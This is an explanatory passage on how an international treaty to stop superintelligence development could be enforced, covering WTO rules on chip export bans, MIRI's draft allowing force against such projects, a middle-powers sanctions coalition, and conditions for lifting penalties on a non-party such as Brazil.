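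The parties would first have to define toleration. A workable test would be whether a government had received evidence about a named data centre and done nothing within, say, 90 days. Under the law of state responsibility, a state may break its own obligations to another state in response to a wrongful act by that state, but Brazil's hosting of inference wouldn't count as one. The parties could still withhold aid or other benefits that they didn't owe Brazil. If they punished Brazil in ways that broke WTO rules, they would have to rely on the exceptions in those rules. They would also need an exception to ban chip exports to Brazil, because the WTO's rules on goods generally prohibit export bans.

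MIRI's draft allows much harsher measures against anyone, party or not, who is moving towards superintelligence. Parties would normally try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council first, but could then sabotage a project, seize its chips or destroy them by military force. The draft justifies this as self-defence. Many lawyers would reject that justification without an actual or imminent armed attack, and a non-party has not consented to the treaty. The draft does not suggest using force to stop ordinary inference, and force would be far out of proportion to excessive chatbot use.

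*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes that states with less power than the United States or China agree on penalties in advance and impose them together, so that retaliation would fall on the whole group instead of one member. The penalties would rise from tighter export controls to complete economic isolation. The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. The EU and India together would roughly meet both conditions. Such a group would have far fewer chips to withhold than a coalition led by the United States and China, so its main leverage would be access to its markets.

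The treaty also needs a rule for lifting penalties. For example, if Brazil started requiring data centres to report the inference they ran for users in party states, the parties could restore its chip supply without waiting for it to join. Without such a rule, a government already under sanctions would gain little by cooperating, and might gain more by inviting in more companies that wanted to avoid the limit.
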